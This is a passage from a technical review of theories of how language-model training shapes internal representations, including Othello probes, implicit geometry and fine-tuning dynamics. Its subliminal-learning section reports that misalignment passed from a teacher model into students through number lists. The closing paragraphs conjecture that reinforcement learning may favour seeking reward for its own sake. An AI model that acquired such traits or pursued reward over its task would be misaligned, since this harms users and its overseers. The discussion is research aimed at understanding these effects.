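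For Conditioned Majority, the attribution method traced the mark to pre-caching in the model with separate weights, but showed no clear pattern in the ordinary model. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model learned a less robust shortcut.

### Why an Othello network represents irrelevant squares

Rofin and colleagues wanted to explain why probes decode an Othello board less accurately at squares that make no difference to the next move. They trained a six-layer transformer on about 5 million random games and applied their method to relevant and irrelevant squares. They counted an occupied square as relevant if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part of the gradient on the representation. Positive values mean that the part helped to build the representation.

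| Part of the gradient | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the interval for direct learning includes zero, while the intervals for pre-caching and circuit sharing are positive. This explains why the network represents these squares at all, and why it represents them less well. It also explains why Vafa and colleagues found that such networks tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves, since direct learning does not train a network to tell those boards apart.

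Circuit sharing seems to matter more than pre-caching here. Judging by interval midpoints, its estimated influence on irrelevant squares is about three times as large. A square that is irrelevant now is often relevant at another turn or in another game, and the same weights track it in every case.

The intervals come from one training run, so they do not include differences between runs. Because the method takes a lot of compute, the researchers applied it only to the 16 central squares and to every fourth turn, and the results for individual squares were noisy. A myopic network represented the board much less well, which suggests that pre-caching plays a role. But it also trained less stably and predicted moves less accurately, so generally poorer training may partly explain its weaker board representation.

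### How much pre-caching happens in language

Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that had no access to earlier positions. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

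They also tested whether ordinary training worsens the current prediction to improve later ones. They gave a new model the ordinary model's states for all earlier positions and trained it only on the current token. Its loss was 3.26, so ordinary training worsens the current prediction at most slightly. The gap in loss between myopic and ordinary training did grow with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, though those runs started from trained models rather than random weights.

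Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny four-layer models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching. Differences in data, model size, length of training and method may all contribute to the disagreement. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the matrices that turn earlier states into keys and values for attention. Rofin and colleagues block the gradient after those matrices, so the matrices are not trained on how later positions use their output. This restricts the model more than only removing the incentive to prepare for later tokens would.

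The small models did not need pre-caching for grammar. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones, and direct learning influenced these features more than pre-caching. The exception was a token's position in the original story, to which pre-caching contributed more than direct learning in the middle layers. The model had to infer this position because each training text was an excerpt with a random starting point.

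Retraining a large model to trace its features would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B the same team used a substitute. They took about 14,600 features from a sparse autoencoder, removed each one at a position where it was active, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The ratio

Q = (total divergence at later positions) / (divergence for the next token)

is high if a feature mainly affects later tokens. Under some assumptions, including that the model fits its data perfectly, it approximates the ratio of pre-caching to direct learning near the end of training. It gives no information about how the feature first arose.

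Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common at both extremes. A feature for class and method definitions in code had the highest Q, and one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages had the lowest. Steering with high-Q features made the model produce more code and punctuation.

Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and found that the maps relied less on features with high Q. If pre-caching were the main source of look-ahead, these features should be especially useful for predicting later tokens, so the researchers regard the result as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, a linear map from one state can only use information that predicts a later token by itself. A feature recording that the text is inside a method definition might be of little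 use for predicting the token five places on until attention combines it with what comes in between.

Their result also concerns average text, where deliberate preparation may be rare. By swapping a planned rhyme, Gurnee and colleagues showed that some states do prepare for later words. But they used an already trained model, so their experiment does not show whether the model learned to plan from the loss at the rhyme or from the loss at the words before it.

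## Theories of how training forms representations

Most theories that try to predict which representations training will produce start by throwing the network away.

### Hidden states as free variables

Suppose that each distinct context x has its own hidden state h_x, and that gradient descent can move this vector directly instead of changing the layers that compute it. Let π_x be the share of training positions that have context x, and let q_xy be the share of those at which token y comes next. With very small steps, the vectors move as

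dh_x/dt = π_x Σ_y (q_xy − p_xy) w_y

dw_y/dt = Σ_x π_x (q_xy − p_xy) h_x

The unembedding vectors move in directions set by the hidden states, and vice versa, so the equations for their motion must be solved together.

In real text, most tokens never follow most contexts. A softmax cannot produce a probability of zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the logits of tokens that occur and those that don't, and the vectors grow without limit. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out the shape that the vectors approach as they grow. They assumed that D is at least V, added a penalty on the squared lengths of the vectors, and studied the lowest point of the total as the penalty shrinks to zero. The logit table then approaches

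L ≈ L_in + R·L_mm

where R grows without limit. The finite part L_in sets the odds among the tokens that do follow a context. L_mm depends only on which tokens can follow which contexts, not on how often they do. In each of its rows, the tokens that occur have equal entries, and every other token's entry is at least 1 lower. Among all tables that meet this requirement, L_mm has the smallest sum of singular values.

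The table gives the frequency of tokens A, B and C after each of three contexts, and logits of the predicted form.

| Context | Frequencies of A, B, C | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | R/3 | R/3 | −2R/3 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | R/3 + 1.1 | R/3 − 1.1 | −2R/3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | −R/3 | −R/3 | 2R/3 |

To get the terms in R, we assign 1 to each token that can follow the context and 0 to the others, then subtract the row's average. This method gives L_mm exactly in this example, and Zhao and colleagues found it a good approximation more generally. Contexts 1 and 2 have the same terms in R because the same tokens can follow both.

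If the vectors are the shortest ones that produce these logits, the cosine similarity of h_1 and h_2 is 0.82 at R = 10 and 0.98 at R = 100. As R goes to infinity, h_1 and h_2 approach the same direction, and h_3 approaches the opposite one. But they get close to this limit only when some probabilities are extremely small. In context 1, the model gives C a probability of about 0.00002 at R = 10 and about 10⁻⁴⁴ at R = 100.

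Zhao and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and a width of 128, on about 400 distinct contexts from children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. The similarities between its hidden states closely resembled those predicted from the data alone. For example, the hidden states for "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" ended up close together because similar words follow both contexts. This pattern appeared early in training, well before the loss reached its minimum.

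Large models have D far below V and never reach the minimum loss. The theory also relies on which tokens "can" follow a context, but nearly every long context in web text occurs once, so the data contain only one continuation for it. Taken literally, the theory then predicts that all contexts that preceded the same token will collapse to one direction. A model that did this would have memorised its training data. Real networks treat similar contexts similarly because the same weights process them. The theory treats hidden states as free variables, so it leaves out this effect of shared weights.

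### Which distinctions come first

The same table of ones and zeros may predict the order of learning. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) split the centred table into its singular directions and called each one a concept. In an artificial language with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is a tulip", the largest direction separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

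They proved that larger directions appear first, but only if the squared error replaces the cross-entropy loss. With small, balanced starting vectors, the strength s of a direction in the logits then follows

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

where σ is its singular value in the data. Growth is slow while s is tiny, then fast, and it levels off at σ. Starting from s = 0.001, a direction with σ = 4 reaches half its final strength at time 1.04, and one with σ = 1 at time 3.45. A two-layer transformer trained on the artificial language with the usual loss also learned in this order. It could tell animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, but picked up finer distinctions, such as living in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

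A person would not recognise most of these "concepts". Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine the signs of the top five to seven directions to isolate groups such as past-tense verbs or months in ordinary text. They found similar groups in GPT-2, but took the directions from the model's own unembedding matrix because the data table required too much computation. This shows that the matrix has interpretable groups, but doesn't test whether the data table predicts them.

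Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, found a related order in the vectors that a network looks up for its input tokens. With small random starting weights, these vectors first reflect which answers each token tends to occur with, and only later how the answer depends on the other tokens in the context. When a model learned addition, its vectors for numbers first formed a line and later separated into odd and even. Each extra context token in a statistic multiplies the corresponding gradient term by another small factor, so terms involving more context tokens have little effect until the weights have grown. Yao and colleagues also computed the statistics directly from real text and found a cycle among the weekdays. The loop of weekdays in Llama's hidden states may therefore come in large part from the text.

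### Why concept directions become parallel

None of this explains why the difference between the representations of "king" and "queen" should be parallel to that between "man" and "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons, using a model in which yes-or-no concepts generate the text. Each token corresponds to one setting of all the concepts, while each context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

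Their first argument is purely about probabilities. Let v be the difference between the unembedding vectors of two tokens that differ only in gender. Then h·v is the log-odds of one token against the other. If these log-odds are the same constant for every such pair, in every context that leaves gender open, then any two of the differences v have the same inner product with every h from those contexts. They can therefore differ only in directions that those hidden states never use. The condition holds when the concepts are independent, but it's a lot to ask of language. (It is stricter than Marconato and colleagues' criterion for parallel vectors, which lets the log-odds vary between contexts as long as they stay proportional.)

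The second argument drops that condition and relies on gradient descent. Some contexts settle the gender, which makes one token of each pair impossible. Let h_1 be the hidden state when the gender is female and h_0 when it is male. Training has to drive v·h_1 towards plus infinity and v·h_0 towards minus infinity, which Jiang and colleagues represent by the loss

exp(−v·h_1) + exp(v·h_0)

If h_1 and h_0 stay fixed, this is a classification problem with two data points. By a known theorem, gradient descent on such a loss turns v towards the direction that separates the points by the widest margin. With h_1 = (2, 1) and h_0 = (−1, 1), that direction is (2, −1), whatever the starting value of v. The two points are the same for every pair of tokens, so all the differences end up parallel. The preference for one solution among many that fit the data equally well is called an implicit bias. Here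 it acts slowly, because the error in the direction shrinks only like one over the logarithm of the training time.

When the hidden states are trained as well, starting at right angles and with equal lengths, the difference h_1 − h_0 also becomes parallel to v. This alignment cannot be inferred from outputs alone, because models with the same output distributions can have any angle between these two vectors. The alignment might explain why ordinary cosine similarity is often informative in practice.

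In simulations with three to seven concepts and a width equal to the number of concepts, the average cosine similarities were between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2, the difference between the hidden states for French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned more closely with differences between matching French and Spanish words than with most unrelated differences, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. The theorem covers a single concept, and training on several at once can couple their directions. Liu and colleagues' later theorem does not require analyzing gradient descent, but it assumes a model that already predicts perfectly.

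### What happens in real training runs

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the geometry at many checkpoints of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They took the final position's hidden state in the last layer for thousands of texts and computed the effective rank, which is

exp(−Σ_i r_i log r_i)

where r_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6.

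The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank did not.

| Phase | Effective rank | What changed in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls quickly | Repetitive text that ignores the context |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Rises two- to threefold | Probabilities increasingly match counts of short phrases in the training data |
| "Compression-seeking" | Falls | Most of the improvement on trivia questions |

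The pattern held for models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, including in their intermediate layers. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of another expansion and compression late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases with essentially the free-variable model, a linear network with orthogonal inputs, so that each hidden state moves independently. They set D below V. Vectors for common tokens separate first and then spread out. Vectors for rare tokens have to share the directions already in use, and each direction grows in proportion to its current strength, so variance concentrates in the strongest one. This compression, the third phase, disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent, when D was no longer smaller than V, or when the loss was squared error. The proof of the theorem on learning order uses squared error, so the theorem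 may not apply to training that includes the third phase.

Some measures rise during training and then level off, rather than rising and falling. Viswanathan and Park (2025), in *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, found this pattern in all their statistics of the spread, asymmetry and tails of the logits in a small Pythia model. So a phase that appears in one measure of the geometry does not necessarily reflect a phase in the whole network.

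Compression is different from discarding the weak directions. Keeping only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B's representation reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 84% to 23%, roughly chance, while removing only those ten barely changed its accuracy.

Training after pretraining changes the effective rank again. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the rank rose while the model learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model did better than before on competition mathematics when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. The fall in rank may reflect a narrower range of solutions. Li and colleagues call their evidence primarily correlational, and their results on training after pretraining come from a single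 sequence of training stages.

#### A proof for D smaller than V

Choi, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, dropped the assumption that D is at least V. They proved that gradient descent from random starting vectors reaches good predictions when D is only of the order of √V. However, their proof is limited to single-token contexts, so the model has no attention, and each hidden state is a vector looked up for the current token.

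They measure success by the relative prediction gain,

(log V − loss) / (log V − entropy)

where the entropy is the lowest possible loss. The gain is 0 for uniform guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With high probability, it stays above 7/8 for all but the first 1/D of the training run. The proof uses the fact that the curvature of the softmax loss, added up over all logit directions, is at most 1 for each context. With enough dimensions, some direction must have little curvature, and from there the proof shows that a point with a poor loss and almost no gradient still has a way down.

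Achieving 7/8 of the possible gain over uniform guessing would be a weak result for a language model. If V is 50,000 and the entropy is 3 nats, uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the guarantee would allow a loss nearly one nat above the optimum. The theorem also doesn't cover language data, because it requires the log-probabilities to be bounded and, once centred, to form a table of small fixed rank. The bound means every token must be possible after every other, which excludes the pairs that never occur, and those pairs produce the geometry in Zhao and colleagues' account. Choi and colleagues prove a result only about predictions, and leave open which arrangement of vectors training finds.

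If a model uses the same vectors for input and output, a token that never appeared as a context can still acquire a useful vector, because training updates the vector based on how well the model predicts that token. Under further conditions, the model provably predicts well from such tokens too.

#### What accurate prediction implies about token vectors

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, skips the training process and asks what any sufficiently accurate model must have learned. The answer concerns the Hellinger distance, a measure between 0 and 1 of how much two distributions differ. For tokens u and v, let H be the distance between the distributions of contexts in which they occur. Then, under regularity conditions,

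√(1 − e^(−c·d)) − e₀ ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−C·d)) + e₀, with e₀ = √(ε/f)

Here d is the squared distance between w_u and w_v, c and C are constants that depend on the model, ε is the average KL divergence from the true next-token distribution, and f is the frequency of the rarer token. Two tokens must therefore have nearby vectors if and only if their contexts are similar.

The bounds are uninformative unless ε is smaller than f. For a token that makes up one in 10,000 of the text, an average divergence of 0.01 nats gives an error term of 10, but H can't exceed 1. Stretching the coordinates of W and compensating in h changes d but not H or ε, so the constants c and C have to absorb the difference, and the bounds are loose for a badly stretched model. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.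 Wang agrees with Zhao and colleagues that tokens with similar contexts end up close together, but Wang's measure accounts for how often each context occurs, while Zhao and colleagues consider only whether it occurs.

### One training step on one example

A less ambitious theory describes how a single update changes the model's other predictions. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a formula for this change that applies to any network with a softmax. Suppose the model trains on context x with correct token c, and we measure the log-probabilities in another context x′.

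1. The error at the logits for x is G = p(x) − e_c, the familiar gradient of the loss.
2. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the logits for x with respect to the weights θ. A step of size η changes the weights by −η J(x)ᵀG.
3. To first order, the logits for x′ change by J(x′) times that, which is −η K G with K = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ.
4. The softmax turns a change in logits into a change in log-probabilities by subtracting its average, weighted by p(x′). Call that operation A.

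Altogether,

Δ log p(·|x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, c)

G contains the model's error, K (the empirical neural tangent kernel) measures how similarly the weights affect the two contexts, and A accounts for competition between tokens in x′.

If only W trains, K is the number h′·h times the identity matrix, and the formula is easy to check by hand. In the toy model, h = (1, 0) and the correct token is B. Suppose the other context has h′ = (0.8, 0.6), and B starts there with probability 0.25. With a step size of 0.5, the formula predicts that the log-probability of B there rises by 0.50. It actually rises by 0.45, which takes the probability to 0.40, although the training example contained no evidence that B was correct in that context. If h′ pointed away from h, the same step would have made B less likely in the other context.

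#### What the formula predicts about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses the formula to suggest why fine-tuning strengthens certain hallucinations. If K is large for two questions, training a model on the answer to one also makes that answer's phrases and facts more probable in response to the other. This effect could also explain why fine-tuned models sometimes repeat simple phrases.

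It also describes a "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers over the worse one. When training pushes one token's probability down, the gradient raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so most of the freed probability goes to the token that is already most likely. In the toy model, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A step of size 2 on the logits against C changes these to 0.97, 0.03 and 0.001. B loses almost three quarters of its probability, though the step was aimed at C. If B is the preferred answer, the upward push on B has to outweigh this loss, and after long training it may not. That would explain why too much DPO has been observed to make even the desired answers less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct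 Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to errors that grow fastest along the directions in which the loss is most curved, and reports that an optimiser designed to avoid such directions reduces the effect.

Using the formula over many steps requires some stability in K, which changes as the weights do. In theory, K stays almost fixed in very wide networks trained with small learning rates. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that Ren and Sutherland checked a weaker condition for fine-tuning, namely that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same. Long answers complicate the analysis further because every token of one answer affects every token of another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies the analysis by considering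 only the first token of the reply.

#### Opening up the kernel

K has as many entries as there are pairs of tokens, and computing it exactly takes gradients with respect to every weight. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, rewrite it in terms of hidden states. With g = e_y − p for the trained example and g′ for the observed one, the change in the observed token's log-probability is

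η [ (g′·g)(h′·h) + (Wᵀg′)ᵀ B (Wᵀg) ]

where B is the product of the two Jacobians of the final hidden states with respect to the weights below W. The first term comes from updating W, as in the hand calculation. It's large when the two examples involve the same tokens. The second term passes through W and can link different tokens whose unembedding vectors are similar. To avoid computing B, they follow only the direct path along the residual stream, which leaves a sum of inner products between the two contexts' hidden states, layer by layer, plus a count of shared tokens. One forward pass per example is then enough.

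They tested this by asking which example in another language matched an English one. On arithmetic problems, the first term alone found the match 44.5% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both terms together found it 60.0% of the time. On general-knowledge questions, the figures were 48.8% and 62.5%. A slower method that uses gradients scored 37.0% on arithmetic and 69.4% on general knowledge, so the approximation isn't always the better choice. Fine-tuning on the 5% of a training set selected with the score gave 63.6% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 61.0% for a random 5%.

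The formula also separates two kinds of forgetting, collision and erosion. In a collision, one update contradicts something the model was confident about. The squared length of g is about 1 when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, but close to 2 when it is nearly certain of a wrong one, so these updates are easy to detect and filter out. Erosion is the sum of many weak conflicts. Filtering by size doesn't help with erosion, but Ren and colleagues found that presenting the new material in a different response format did.

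### Subliminal learning

If one update changes a model's behaviour in unrelated contexts, then training it to imitate another model's outputs might also transfer traits unrelated to those outputs. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) demonstrated this kind of transfer. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed replies that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

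Misalignment also transferred. A teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code generated lists of numbers, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on these lists sometimes gave violent or otherwise misaligned answers to ordinary questions, while control students almost never did.

The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. It also failed when a model was shown the number lists in its prompt instead of being trained on them. Both failures are evidence against the idea that the numbers contain a hidden message about owls that any model could decode.

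#### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer from teacher to student is almost unavoidable when both start from the same weights θ₀ and take small enough steps. The teacher takes one gradient step on any loss L_T, such as one that trains it to favour owls. The student then takes one step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student's step also lowers L_T, unless it is exactly perpendicular to the teacher's.

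The one-step formula gives a short proof. Write the teacher's step as εδ, where δ = −∇L_T. On an input x, the teacher's logits change by εJδ. The gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities is then about εFJδ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of the softmax. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities moves the student's weights by

ηε JᵀFJδ

The inner product of this step with δ is ηε(Jδ)ᵀF(Jδ), which is ηε times the variance of the entries of Jδ, weighted by the current probabilities. This can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step.

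A model with two weights, a and b, shows why it matters that the teacher and student share starting weights. Let a be the strength of the trait, and let the output on unrelated inputs be a + b. The teacher raises a by 1, so its unrelated output also rises by 1. A student trained by gradient descent to match only this output raises a and b by 0.5 each, and so acquires half the trait. If the student's unrelated output were b − a instead, it would lower a by 0.5 to match the same rise. In a deep network, the starting weights determine J, and therefore which case applies.

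The theorem covers one infinitesimal training step on the teacher's full probabilities. Real students take many steps on sampled and filtered text, so the theorem makes the experiments less surprising but doesn't predict the size of the effect. One of Cloud and colleagues' experiments is closer to the theorem's conditions. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised more than half of the digits in a standard test, while a student with different starting weights learned nothing useful.

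#### Which tokens carry the trait

In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that the output layer links certain tokens. Because D is much smaller than V, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers, much as moving h away from A in the toy model raised C. They found that telling a model it loved one of those numbers made it favour owls. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that transfer doesn't require such links. Most of the transfer came from a small share of positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens, and excluding these positions from the loss largely removed the effect. Changes to early layers mattered most, and even paraphrasing the prompts often prevented transfer.

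Early layers are hard to explain using only W. They fit more easily with the second term in Ren and colleagues' formula, which passes through the weights below the output layer. However, nobody seems to have measured that term in a subliminal learning experiment.

Subliminal learning shows that a model's outputs on a narrow set of inputs carry information about its weights and its behaviour on other inputs. A student with the same initial weights can use this information because small differences in output then correspond to particular changes in those weights. Without that starting point, the same outputs are compatible with many different networks, consistent with the finding that close agreement in KL divergence leaves representations largely undetermined. An auditor with the original weights could therefore in principle learn far more from a fine-tuned model's outputs than one without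 them.

### Optimisers, depth and reinforcement learning

Nearly all of these derivations assume plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with Adam and similar optimisers, which rescale the update to each weight. This rescaling can change which of several equally well-fitting solutions training reaches. Jiang and colleagues still found parallel concept directions when they used Adam in simulations. Zhao and colleagues list Adam's implicit bias as an open question and note that even plain gradient descent may not follow the path in their theorem.

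These theories have a bigger gap in how they treat depth. Free-variable models describe only h and W, so they leave out intermediate layers. The one-step formula includes every layer, but only through K, and Ren and colleagues' approximation recovers the individual layers by ignoring all paths that pass through more than one block. Attention that first locates a token and then uses it depends on those paths.

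Reinforcement learning changes the data as well as the loss. The model samples an answer, a grader scores it, and the update raises or lowers its probability according to the score. The one-step formula still applies with the error G multiplied by the score, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to one such method, GRPO. But each update also changes which answers the model will sample next, so a strategy that becomes slightly more common will be sampled more often and have more chances to be rewarded. Theories of pretraining have no counterpart to this feedback because the training text doesn't depend on what the model does.

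For the same amount of compute, more varied training may favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. This is a conjecture, but a rough count suggests why it might hold. If 1,000 rewarded updates are spread over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced about 100 times, while a strategy that works in all ten can be reinforced every time.

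The count assumes that reinforcing the general strategy in one environment also strengthens it in the others, which means that K in the one-step formula is large between environments. The size of K depends on the model's representations. If the network uses a single direction for "do what the grader wants" in every environment, the updates add up. If it instead represents this goal separately for each kind of task, varied training would give the general strategy much less of an advantage.
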